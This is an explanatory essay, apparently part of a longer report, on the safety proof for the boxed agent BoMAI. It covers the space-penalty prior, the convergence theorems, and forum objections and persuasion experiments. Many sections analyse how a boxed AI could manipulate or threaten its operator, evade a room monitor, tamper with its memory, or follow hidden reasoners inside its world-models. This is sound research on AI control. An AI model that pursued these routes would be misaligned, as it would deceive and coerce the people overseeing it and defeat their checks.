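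4. Each large model uses more space than μ, so w(ρ) shrinks faster than w(μ) as β gets smaller. For any c, a small enough β makes w(μ) / w(ρ) greater than c. The chance that BoMAI keeps returning to large models is then less than 1/c.

A simplified version of the 2020 prior shows how small β may have to be. Let the weight of a model be β^ℓ times a share that depends only on its program, with the shares of all programs adding up to 1. If v is the share of the true program, then

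w(ρ) / w(μ) ≤ β / ((1 − β) × v).

If v is one in a billion, β has to be about 10⁻¹¹ for the bound on the failure probability to be 1%. At β = 1/10, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A much milder penalty is enough to outweigh a single model that needs 20 more cells, but the lemma has to exclude all the large models together, including those that need only one more cell. A milder penalty than the bound requires might work in practice, but the designers don't know μ, so they don't know v either.

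Making β as small as possible doesn't avoid the problem, because the penalty also applies to the true model, μ. If μ needed 1,000 cells, the penalty factor on its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹ with β at 1/2 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ with β at 1/10. The bound on exploration in Theorem 1 has w(μ) in its denominator, so lowering β from 1/2 to 1/10 would raise the bound by roughly 700 orders of magnitude. BoMAI's reliance on the mentor would still fade, but the theorem would allow it to take vastly longer. With β at 0, only models without a working tape would remain, and μ would probably not be one of them.

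The lemma has to hold for every policy BoMAI might follow. BoMAI's policy depends on its most probable model, which depends on β, so changing β may change what BoMAI does and learns. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove the lemma for whichever policy makes the probability lowest.

### Theorem 5: the most probable model becomes benign

**Theorem 5 (eventual benignity).** As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI's most probable model is benign in every episode after some episode i₀ approaches 1.

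The proof puts three facts together:

1. By Hutter's theorem, with probability 1, BoMAI's most probable model is ε-accurate on policy in every episode after some point.
2. By the Space Requirements Assumption, with probability 1, every model that is ε-accurate and non-benign uses more space than μ.
3. By Lemma 1, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, BoMAI's most probable model never uses more space than μ after some point.

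Suppose all three facts hold and both of these points have passed. If BoMAI's most probable model were non-benign, it would be accurate by the first fact, and so would use more space than μ by the second. The third fact rules this out, so the model must be benign in every later episode. The first two facts have probability 1, so the theorem holds with at least the probability of the third.

The order of the two limits matters because the designers choose β before running BoMAI, and that choice fixes the probability that a suitable i₀ exists. A smaller β brings this probability closer to 1, but running more episodes doesn't. If β guarantees a probability of 0.99, the theorem still allows a 1% chance that BoMAI keeps returning to non-benign models however long it runs. The theorem also doesn't give the value of i₀ or a way to recognise when it has passed. A smaller β might even delay i₀, since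 the true model would start with less weight.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that BoMAI is "probably asymptotically unambitious" because an agent that plans with a benign model has no incentive to shape the outside world. "Probably" refers to the choice of β, and "asymptotically" to the wait until i₀. They also assume, as they say all results in computer science do, that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. The theorem therefore covers whether BoMAI has a reason to arrange tampering, but not what it would believe after tampering had occurred.

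### A bias against one class of hypotheses

Premise 4 of the 2022 argument is that the agent has no strong prior bias against the proximal hypothesis. The space penalty is such a bias, and designers can create it from a fact about timing, without finding the room, the operator or the reward in any learned model. In the real setup, everything that determines an episode's reward has happened by the time the door opens, so a machine that must finish computing the reward by then can still model the setup accurately. A machine that models later tampering must do more computation by the same deadline.

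The memory penalty helps only with hypotheses that involve the outside world. Suppose BoMAI has one model in which reward is the operator's honest opinion, and another in which it is whatever number reaches the memory cell before the timestep ends. Both are benign, and both have to simulate the operator to predict accurately. The penalty favours whichever needs fewer cells, which could be either. With β at 1/10, a difference of three cells would change the odds by a factor of 1,000, and the designers wouldn't know in which direction. So the proximal hypothesis about the reward channel inside the room remains as available as before.

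In the forum discussion, Wei Dai objected to the word "benign" partly for this reason. He expected that a BoMAI benign in this sense would still hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward, if it could. When Cohen updated the paper in May 2019, he explained that the title said "unambitious" because that was the property he had formally shown.

### Does modelling more of the world take more memory?

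Theorem 5 depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which nobody has proved. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a simpler claim, that a model of a larger environment needs more memory. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, where people compared their reinforcement learning programs on a collection of simulated tasks.

For each task, they took the agents that performed above the median and used a neural network. They measured the size of the environment by the number of variables in its state, and an agent's memory by the width of its network's widest hidden layer. Then they picked the agent with the smallest memory. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of pixels says little about how complex the environment is. Several other tasks dropped out because no agent qualified. On 3 September 2019, ten tasks remained:

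| Task | State variables | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Tasks with more variables generally have wider networks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the two columns, but the number of variables isn't the only thing that matters. The two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of variables, but the harder one has a network four times as wide. Walker2d has almost twice as many variables as Acrobot, but their networks are equally wide.

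The measure of memory is also rough. The people who posted these agents wanted high scores and had no particular reason to make their networks small, so narrower networks might have done as well. Several of the agents use methods such as deep Q-learning, which learns how good each action is without learning to predict the environment. For those agents, the table reflects the memory needed to act well, while the assumption is about the memory needed to predict.

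A larger problem is that Cohen and colleagues tested a different claim from the one they need. Pendulum and Ant are unrelated systems, but BoMAI's non-benign models would have to simulate the same room as its benign ones, plus some of what lies outside. They propose a better test, which would compare an environment with a second one that contains all of the first and more, but they had found no such data. The 2021 paper moves the original comparison from an appendix to the main text but uses the same ten tasks.

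Even that test could only show a tendency, but the assumption covers every accurate non-benign model. One exception would break the proof, because Lemma 1 excludes only models that use more space than μ. If a non-benign model used the same space or less, no choice of β would be sure to remove it. Cohen and colleagues say that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They present the comparison as a proof of concept, showing that the assumption is testable, and suggest that someone might derive it from other reasonable assumptions.

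## How much does the proof guarantee?

Theorem 5 allows BoMAI to plan with non-benign models for any finite number of episodes, even if one of those episodes does permanent damage. Critics raised this and other objections in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. They were discussing the 2019 version of BoMAI, whose prior penalised computing time instead of memory, so some of the objections and replies don't apply to the 2021 version.

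### Harm before convergence

One commenter on the forum post noted that the argument assumes people manage to run enough episodes without a disaster. Another wanted a guarantee for every episode, or at least a limit on the total loss, and asked how long the wait could be. Cohen said the closest thing he had was an appendix that he hadn't yet thought through very carefully.

For this early period, Cohen and colleagues "can only offer informal claims". They argue that BoMAI will quickly learn that if the door opens early, it gets no more reward that episode, and that episodes under the mentor could reinforce this. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, they expect it to learn about the door long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside. By then it would have no use for such plans, since it would believe that an open door ends its reward. They call this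 argument "hand-waving".

BoMAI would probably learn the door rule quickly, because the computer always applies it. Suppose BoMAI starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of models in which rewards continue after an early exit, and those models give a run of zeros a 1 in 1,000 chance. One early exit would shift the odds to about 10 to 1 against those models, and a second would shift them to about 10,000 to 1 against.

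But only the space penalty counts against the stored-value model. This lesson doesn't, because the model also predicts zeros after an early exit and adds only that someone could overwrite them later.

The lemma's proof implies a stronger limit on large models in the early episodes than Lemma 1 states, though this is an inference from the proof. The proof uses a gambler who starts with 1 unit, plays games that never favour him, and has at most a 1/c chance of reaching c units infinitely often. His chance of ever reaching c is also at most 1/c, because if he stopped playing on reaching c, his expected money would be at least c times that chance, and it can't exceed his initial 1 unit. So the probability that BoMAI ever plans with a model larger than μ, including in the first episode, is at most w(ρ) / w(μ), where ρ is the combination of all the larger models.

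With a small enough β, the designers would therefore get much of what the commenter asked for. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, every accurate non-benign model is larger than μ, so the remaining danger before convergence comes from non-benign models that are both inaccurate and small. Cohen took a similar view of the 2019 version, writing that after a certain point BoMAI "has to be confused to be dangerous", like a self-driving car. He couldn't think of a plausible dangerous example, but he didn't put much weight on that because it had taken him months to notice the problem of memory tampering.

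An agent that is wrong about its reward could still do harm. Suppose BoMAI's early rewards fit a crude model in which reward depends on how widely people will repeat its text. BoMAI would then write something designed to spread. The next few rewards might contradict the model, but by then the operator could have carried the text outside. The informal argument is a reason to think this is less likely, since an agent that is wrong about its reward is probably wrong about other things too. But an agent could understand people well and still misunderstand what earns it reward.

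Cohen also considered having the mentor control the first E episodes. He argued that with a large enough E, BoMAI would be benign when it first took control, but might then stop being benign for a time. BoMAI can't check its predictions about its own plans while the mentor is in charge, so a larger E also means those predictions take longer to become accurate.

### Why a smaller β slows learning

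A smaller β also shrinks the prior weight of μ, which raises Theorem 1's bound on exploration, η × H / ( w(πʰ) × w(μ) ). Substituting the 2021 prior for w(μ) shows how fast the bound grows, though this is a derivation and not a result that Cohen and colleagues state. If Z is the constant that makes all the prior weights sum to 1, and S and N_S refer to μ's machine, the bound is

( η × H × Z × S² × N_S / w(πʰ) ) × (1/β)^Space(μ).

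H and Z also depend on β, but they don't cancel the last factor, which grows without limit as β approaches 0. In that limit, nearly all the weight moves to the smallest machines with no bounded tape, so Z approaches 1 and H approaches the logarithm of the number of those machines, which is a positive constant.

The bound limits how much BoMAI explores, not how fast it learns. Designers could lower the bound by choosing a smaller η, but BoMAI would then consult the mentor less and learn more slowly from the mentor's episodes. A limit on the number of episodes with large prediction errors would be more informative. We can get such a limit for the mentor's policy by dividing the bound by the square of the smallest exploration probability that such an error guarantees. That probability contains the factor z³, where z is the lowest probability that BoMAI ever assigns to the truth. Since z can't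 be higher than the starting value of w(μ) × w(πʰ), this limit grows at least as fast as (1/β)^(7 × Space(μ)).

Both formulas give upper limits, and the real delay could be far shorter. Suppose μ needs 1,000 more cells than a crude rival but is otherwise just as probable at the start. The table shows how many episodes μ needs to overtake the rival, depending on how much more probability μ gives to each episode's events than the rival does.

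| β | μ gives twice the probability | μ gives 0.1% more |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 693,000 |
| 1/10 | 3,300 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 36,500 | 25 million |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so safety and learning speed do conflict, but much less than the bounds suggest. The conflict is worst when the rival is nearly right. Until μ or some other good model becomes more probable than the crude rival, BoMAI may plan with that rival, and the proof does not guarantee that an inaccurate rival is benign.

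Wei Dai raised the same conflict about the 2019 version, asking whether any β would make BoMAI both safe and intelligent enough to answer a question like how to build a safe AGI without a box. With a tiny β, he expected the most probable model to do little more than copy random bits. Cohen agreed that it would do so for a long time, but said this wasn't dangerous, so designers should start with a low β and raise it. Dai replied that if they didn't know how wide the safe range was, they could overshoot it.

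Cohen then suggested fixing β at a safe value and excluding models that use less than some minimum amount of computation per episode. The designers would raise the minimum until BoMAI performed at a human level. This would avoid the long wait for better models to overtake crude ones, but the designers would still have to know a safe β.

### Reasoners inside a hypothesis

Dai also worried that a world-model could be a short program that simulates a simple universe, where intelligent life might evolve if the program runs long enough. If the inhabitants worked out that BoMAI reads its predictions from a certain place in their universe, they could put accurate predictions there until the program became BoMAI's most probable model. They could then switch to a false prediction that leads BoMAI to write something that takes control of the operator's mind, and act on our world through the operator.

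Such a model might do well under a time penalty. Simulating quantum physics takes so long that the true model would start with a tiny weight, and a rival that predicted the operator using shortcuts could keep a higher weight for a long time.

Cohen replied that the inhabitants must use some algorithm to make their predictions. A program that ran this algorithm directly would be faster than one that simulated a universe whose inhabitants ran it and later betrayed BoMAI, so the penalty would favour the direct program. Dai answered that the direct program might be much longer. He gave the example of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go there, since listing solutions to every problem along the way could take far more code.

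Paul Christiano made a similar argument by counting bits. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to describe and a fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program with the approximation written into it must contain all N bits, while a program that simulates scientists needs only the n bits, because the scientists can work out the approximation themselves. Cohen answered that a short program could search for good approximations without having any goals, and that adding a plan to betray BoMAI would make it longer. When asked for a search procedure that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on speed or simplicity, he did not have a fully specified algorithm.

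They also disagreed about how much slower the algorithm would run inside the simulated universe. Cohen was 97% confident that it would take at least twice as long. Another commenter replied that a bug in the simulated physics could let the inhabitants run their own code directly on the underlying machine, with no slowdown.

Cohen also defended BoMAI on the grounds that it plans with a single model. He thought a team of such reasoners could take over an agent that averages its models, even if the team held only a fiftieth of the total probability. To influence BoMAI, one of them must have the highest probability on its own. Christiano doubted that this helped, because he thought the simplest model for most possible laws of physics might itself contain a reasoner with goals. Cohen estimated about a one in five chance that such reasoners would dominate the original version at some finite time,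 which he accepted was very high.

Christiano had also found a flaw in that version's prior. It penalised the time a world-model took to run, but not the time needed to construct its program. He assumed that an accurate simulation of physics takes at least 10¹⁵ steps, in which case even a β of 0.999 would divide its weight by about e^(10¹²). With a few extra bits, a program could compute its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table. The time penalty would then have no effect until N became unimaginably large. Cohen agreed, and in May 2019 he changed the prior to depend on the number of states in a model's machine.

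### What the memory penalty changes

In the conference version, Cohen and colleagues specified how a model's weight depends on the length of its machine's bounded tape, but not how it depends on the rest of the machine. The 2021 version specifies this too, which answers the objection about tables. A machine with a table built into its rules needs many states, and each state lowers its weight. A table on the bounded tape takes up cells. A machine can store a table on the unbounded tape without lowering its weight, but it can't move along that tape during an episode.

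The 2021 prior doesn't settle the argument about simulated reasoners. Cohen's replies relied on the computation time these reasoners waste, and the new prior doesn't penalize time. To think during an episode, the inhabitants of a simulated universe would have to fit on the bounded tape, which the prior would penalize heavily. But between episodes the machine has unlimited memory and time, so the inhabitants could choose their predictions then and leave short instructions on the bounded tape. This possibility follows from the tape design, which didn't exist at the time of the forum debate. Lemma 1 still excludes any such model that needs more space than μ.

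One commenter described a harmful model that might need fewer resources. The model contains a reasoner with its own goals, and it correctly predicts the reward for everything the mentor might do. Apart from the text that the reasoner wants BoMAI to write, it predicts a reward of 0 for all other texts. If the reasoner's text earns at least as much as the mentor's best action, BoMAI writes it and receives the predicted reward, so no observed reward contradicts the model. The model also doesn't have to simulate how the operator would respond to the texts it rejects.

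Cohen answered that his penalty counted only the computation for actions that BoMAI took. That answer doesn't work for the memory penalty, because the bounded tape now has a fixed length that must be enough for every action. The true model needs enough cells to predict the operator's response to the most complicated text BoMAI could write, while the harmful model needs only enough for the texts whose responses it computes. If the harmful model used less space than μ, Lemma 1 wouldn't exclude it.

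Cohen also argued that such a model must be either non-benign, because the reasoner picks texts for their effects outside the room, or harmless, because it doesn't. The 2021 definition of "benign" seems to leave a third possibility, in which the reasoner forecasts those effects before the episode and chooses a text on that basis. A forecast isn't caused by the events it predicts, so the model's rewards wouldn't depend on any outside effects of the episode's actions, and the model would count as benign. BoMAI would then be carrying out the plan of a reasoner with goals outside the room, even though BoMAI had no such goals itself.

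A non-benign model might also save space by reusing memory. Once it has finished simulating part of the room, it can erase those cells and use them to simulate something outside. A commenter had pointed out that the operator thinks about what will happen after leaving the room, so simulating the future may help a model predict the operator. Cohen accepted this for approximate models, but he needed only some of the extra work to be useless, since any wasted step adds to the running time. Wasted steps don't necessarily add to memory use, though. The Space Requirements Assumption rules out a tie, which is harder to justify for memory than for time because memory can be reused.

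### The computer and the state of the world

The theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, which is an ordinary assumption for a program with no incentive to tamper with its own hardware. Cohen and colleagues would also run BoMAI on a formally verified operating system, one whose code has been mathematically proved to match its specification. Before convergence, though, BoMAI might plan with a model that gives it a reason to have its memory altered. If it succeeded, the proof would no longer apply, so there would be no guarantee that BoMAI later becomes benign.

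The stronger form of Lemma 1 reduces this risk when the model responsible is larger than μ. Christiano thought the problem was broader. He told Cohen that many other things resemble memory closely enough to cause trouble, and that the theorem rules them out only after enough time has passed for BoMAI to stop acting on them. Cohen accepted that there might be harmful models of a different kind, but he didn't find the theorem's treatment of them unsatisfying. The 2021 version changes the prior but keeps the assumption about the computer.

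It also keeps the assumption that the real world has a well-defined state, which the definition of a benign model depends on. The theorem's guarantee could depend on what that state includes. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic, so that the complete state of the world today fixes everything that happens later, apart from BoMAI's remaining actions. After the last action of an episode, the number the memory cell will hold next week would then be a function of the present state, although nobody could calculate it in practice. Next week's events don't cause the present state, so for that last reward the stored-value model would pass the test for being benign.

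Cohen and colleagues clearly don't intend this, and they could exclude it by allowing only features that physically exist at the time, such as a key press or the charge in a memory cell. But someone would have to specify which functions of the world's state count as physically existing features.

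## What can the agent still do to its reward inside the room?

The sealed room stops BoMAI's plans from reaching the outside world before its rewards are final, but the operator who decides those rewards is in the room with it. If BoMAI writes something that makes the operator enter a higher reward for work that is no better, it has intervened in reward provision without acting through the outside world.

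In the ten-step episode used earlier, honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. Suppose BoMAI works honestly for two steps and then tries to win the operator over. It succeeds with probability 0.8 and gets 1 on each of the remaining eight steps; otherwise it gets nothing more. The expected total is 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6, which is more than 6, so BoMAI makes the attempt.

Under these rules, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is higher than the honest reward per step. That means a chance above 60% if the operator gives 0.6 for honest work, or above 90% if the operator gives 0.9. Waiting makes sense only if it improves the odds. If BoMAI tried at the first step, when it knew less about the operator, and had a 70% chance, its expected reward would be 7 units instead of 7.6. If the operator didn't notice a failed attempt and kept giving 0.6, even a 1% chance of success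 would make an attempt worthwhile.

The theorem about benign models doesn't exclude any of this. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen accepted that "there is no guarantee about what happens to the operator".

### If the operator is the easiest target

One commenter on the forum post expected a powerful BoMAI to manipulate the operator whenever it foresaw a reward below 1, and so never to solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen replied that manipulation is probably hard compared with other tasks, and that designers could make it harder because a mistake here wouldn't be an existential risk. He suggested dividing the room and having a second person watch the operator from the other half. This person could end the episode on seeing anything suspicious, including the operator trying to communicate.

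With the numbers above, a monitor who stopped a little over a quarter of otherwise successful attempts would remove the incentive to manipulate the operator. BoMAI would keep its 1.2 units from the honest steps, but its expected reward from the other eight would fall from 6.4 to below the 4.8 it could earn honestly. This assumes that the monitor can recognize manipulation by watching, but an operator who has been led to a false conclusion may look like one who has learned something.

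The commenter thought that protecting the operator would make the system less safe, because BoMAI has no reason to try anything harder, such as exploiting the computer's circuits, while the operator is easy to manipulate. Suppose honest work has an expected reward of 0.6, manipulating the operator gives the full reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and an electronic route gives it with probability 0.65. BoMAI would choose manipulation. If a monitor reduced manipulation's chance of success to 0.5, BoMAI would choose the electronic route instead.

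Cohen disagreed that the design's safety depends on the operator being easy to manipulate. He said the design is safe because BoMAI has no goals outside the room, which is true only if the box is secure. This answers the objection for a perfect box, but if the box is imperfect, designers who make the operator harder to manipulate also need to look for the agent's next easiest route to reward.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

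BoMAI can also earn undeserved reward with an ordinary wrong answer that convinces the operator. Even a careful operator may accept many more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose BoMAI can think of 1,000 proposals, only one of which works, and the operator misses the flaw in 1% of the bad ones. About ten bad proposals then look as good as the working one. If BoMAI picks at random from the proposals that convince the operator, it picks the right one about one time in 11.

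Cohen and colleagues reply that this kind of deception isn't dangerous, so people can adjust the setup until it works, as they do with current systems. In their example, someone finds a fault in a proposal that BoMAI had made convincing. A team of operators who now understand the problem better enters the room to evaluate a new proposal. In the next episode, they ask BoMAI for the best argument that this proposal will fail. If the argument persuades them, they go back for another proposal, which they are now better able to judge.

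Myopia helps here because BoMAI gains nothing from defending its earlier proposal and will attack it as hard as the operators' rewards encourage it to. An agent that counted reward across episodes might defend the proposal to protect its reputation. The operators may also get better at spotting bad proposals, but their error rate has to fall faster than the number of proposals BoMAI can search grows. In the example, if experience cut the error rate from 1% to 0.01%, there would usually be no convincing bad proposal among the 1,000. But a more capable BoMAI might search a million proposals, and about 100 bad ones would then get through.

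The method also requires people to discover errors. The cancer researcher can do this by leaving to test a proposal. But Cohen said he would also ask BoMAI how to make a safe AGI that needs no box, and testing a flawed answer to that question might itself cause a disaster. Without a safe test, the operators would have only BoMAI's criticism to rely on.

That criticism may be wrong too, since BoMAI writes it to convince. Dai pointed out that the operators would need another episode for a reply to the criticism, then another for a reply to that reply. If every argument had three plausible replies, following them all to a depth of five would take 363 episodes. Cohen accepted that the number grows exponentially, but hoped the operators would get better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, until sound arguments became the easiest way for BoMAI to convince them. Dai thought the operators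 might instead keep discovering new arguments that fool people.

Dai also objected to fixing manipulation by trial and error. If designers block each form of manipulation they find and run the system again, the agent may find another, and that one might be catastrophic. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of producing a catastrophic form. Designers who persist for 20 rounds instead of abandoning the design after one raise their total risk from 2% to about 33%. Cohen didn't share this intuition, because BoMAI would choose its methods for their effect on reward in the room and wouldn't be aiming at catastrophe. His argument could mean that the risk per round is far below 2%, but any fixed risk would still accumulate over repeated rounds.

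### Putting an opponent in the room

In the boxed version of AI debate described earlier, a second agent is meant to look for the flaws so that the operators don't have to. Cohen and colleagues give theoretical reasons for this design but do not report testing it.

In the forum discussion, Dai asked what the operator should do if debater A claims that debater B is manipulating the operator and that reading any more of B's text is dangerous. The operator can't read B's defence without taking that risk, and A may have invented the charge because it was losing.

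Cohen first suggested that the operator should stop reading B and pick the winner at random, with a 25% chance for A. A debater who expected to win more than a quarter of the time would then have no reason to accuse the other falsely. But Dai noticed that this rewards real manipulation. If B tries to manipulate the operator and A stops it, B still wins 75% of the time. Both sides might then race to manipulate the operator first.

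Cohen then proposed that the operator keep reading and have A explain what B is doing. This works if, for two equally able agents, exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out. Dai compared the operator to a computer with a bug that lets certain incoming data take control of it. If people have a comparable weakness, no explanation from A will help while B's text keeps arriving. Dai couldn't find an argument in the original debate paper for assuming that exposing manipulation is easier, and Cohen had little to add. The boxed version removes a debater's reason to seize power outside the room, but it relies on the same untested assumption about the judge as ordinary debate.

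### How well do people resist persuasion?

Persuasion experiments give some idea of how hard it is to change a person's judgement by text alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

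The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of researching them. The table shows the average shift that each group produced compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
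|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and had seen what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The AI's lead over them disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a human pace, with about 55 words per message after a 92-second delay instead of its usual 294 words in under a second. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

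Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

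### From survey participants to a trained operator

None of these experiments measured whether a system could make a trained judge enter a false score. The participants gave opinions on policies, where there may be no correct answer, and they had no duty to be sceptical. An operator, by contrast, could spend days on one proof and refuse to reward any step they couldn't follow. Even the AI systems fell far short of total control, moving people by an average of only about 13 points out of 100.

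BoMAI could still benefit from a shift of that size, though. In a hypothetical case where persuasion raised each reward from 0.6 to 0.73, BoMAI would receive 7.3 over the episode instead of 6. It could do this while still producing work, without making a sudden attempt that someone might notice.

The operator would know that the text came from an AI system, whereas the experimenters didn't tell their participants this. Knowing may not help much, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. They coached only the persuaders, so their results don't show whether training helps people resist persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), but this doesn't show how far those participants moved in total.

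Limits on text should help. Dai suggested restricting the length of each answer and the number of exchanges, and estimated that if both were large enough, the probability that something like hypnosis would be BoMAI's best strategy was above 0.9. The slowed-down AI is evidence that such limits weaken persuasion, but it still matched coached elite debaters, who moved people by nearly ten points. Short answers would also make BoMAI less useful for complicated research.

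Other differences favour BoMAI. The systems in the experiments had a few minutes with a stranger and followed a general instruction to persuade with information. BoMAI could have far longer with an operator whose responses it had recorded over many episodes, and it would choose every word for its effect on the reward. The seal also keeps the operator from looking things up online or calling a colleague. We can't infer from the experiments how often a well-trained operator would give in, but given their results, we shouldn't assume that expertise and good intentions are enough protection, especially against a system much more capable than those of 2026.

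### Threats

BoMAI might also try to get a high reward by threatening damage in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously than deception, because BoMAI doesn't care about the outside world and so would have no incentive to disable the threat.

They give two reasons for thinking it isn't extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does, knowingly or unknowingly, after leaving the room. A threatened operator can therefore keep the threat from being carried out by doing nothing outside, so BoMAI would find it hard to make a credible threat. Second, even if BoMAI could make some credible threat, a threat of existential catastrophe probably wouldn't be the most credible one available.

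BoMAI's indifference also weakens its bargaining position. Once it has received the last reward of the episode, it gains nothing by keeping a promise to prevent the damage, so an operator who understands this has little reason to give in. The operator can instead press the door button, and BoMAI then gets no reward for the remaining steps.

Doing nothing is a good defence if any harm would depend on text from the present episode, because the operator can discard that text. It works less well if people outside are already using BoMAI's earlier advice. Suppose BoMAI tells the operator that a design it supplied last year has a dangerous fault, and offers to correct it in return for high rewards. If the fault is real, doing nothing won't fix it. BoMAI would have had no reason to plant the fault last year, since it wasn't trying to increase this year's rewards then, but it could exploit an accidental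 fault or invent one.

The point about existential threats limits how bad the threatened outcome is likely to be, but BoMAI still has an incentive to threaten, because a smaller, more believable threat could earn the same reward. BoMAI will make one whenever it expects the operator to give in often enough, and the operator's fear may not match how credible the threat is.

### Indifferent is not harmless

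An operator who resists every threat may still carry harmful advice out of the room. When two answers earn the same reward, as in the earlier example, BoMAI might happen to pick the harmful one. If the operator doesn't foresee the damage and would give the harmful answer 0.91 and the harmless one 0.90, BoMAI will prefer the harmful answer.

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* gave a more ordinary example, in which BoMAI recommends building wind farms that kill so many birds that pests multiply. A system that kept running could respond to the new information, but BoMAI's episode is over by then and nobody can penalise it for the advice. The operator can give lower rewards for similar plans in later episodes. BoMAI would then learn to avoid plans that the operator now recognises as bad, but it would still ignore any damage that the operator couldn't predict.

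Dai was more worried about the operator's beliefs. BoMAI might persuade the operator to adopt a worldview that called for generosity towards BoMAI, or give a series of answers that felt extremely insightful. The operator might then want to share these ideas, and if they were wrong but persuasive enough to spread, they could permanently limit what humanity achieves. BoMAI would have chosen the ideas for their effect on the operator, without planning their spread, but the same qualities might make them attractive to others.

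Cohen agreed that a superintelligence trying to corrupt humanity's values would probably succeed. He thought BoMAI was much less likely to do so by accident while trying to please someone in a closed room, because extreme outcomes are rare when nothing is trying to cause them. He compared the worry to the fear that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which people were right to check. He also said nobody could completely rule out side effects, since BoMAI's effects on the outside world are the only reason to use it.

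The persuasion experiments give him limited support. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so one conversation may not change someone's mind for long. But BoMAI's operators would have many conversations, and the experiments didn't test whether repetition makes the effect last. Even if the effect fades, BoMAI could still influence its reward, because it needs the operator's good opinion only until the operator enters the last number. An operator could also act on bad advice the same afternoon.

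Designers could give BoMAI a reason to offer good advice by delaying its reward until the results were known. But BoMAI would then also have a reason to influence those results, or whoever reported them, because its reward would again depend on the outside world. As long as the reward has to be final before the door opens, people outside must check the advice themselves before they use it.

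## Does the reasoning apply to systems trained by deep reinforcement learning?

Premise 1 holds for BoMAI because its designers wrote the calculation of expected reward into its program. A system like ChatGPT contains no such calculation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an action. A separate training program uses reward to adjust these numbers, which may or may not produce a network that aims at reward.

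The simplest method of this kind is called REINFORCE. When action a in situation s earns a reward R, the training program changes the network's numbers, θ, by the rule

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π_θ(a | s),

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, ∇ gives the direction of change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot's network has a single number θ, which starts at 0, and the robot puts litter in a bin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), or 0.5. If it does so and earns a reward of 1, then with α = 1 the number rises to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The reward only scales the change. The network need not receive it as an input or represent it in any way.

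### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning probably won't make reward a system's main goal. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever an AI system puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising trash and gripping it. Once the system can understand the button, it could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to do so again, and its training has given it no reason to want that. If it aims to have the trash put away, it has a reason not to press, because pressing would turn it into a system that presses buttons instead of putting trash away.

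Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward, arguing that it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in a maze, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't organise their lives around doing so.

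Some learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent, in effect, to try everything. Turner compares this to a learning process that could force a person to cross the world for a very rewarding drug. People who never try the drug don't come to crave it, and an AI system doesn't have to experiment with its reward button either.

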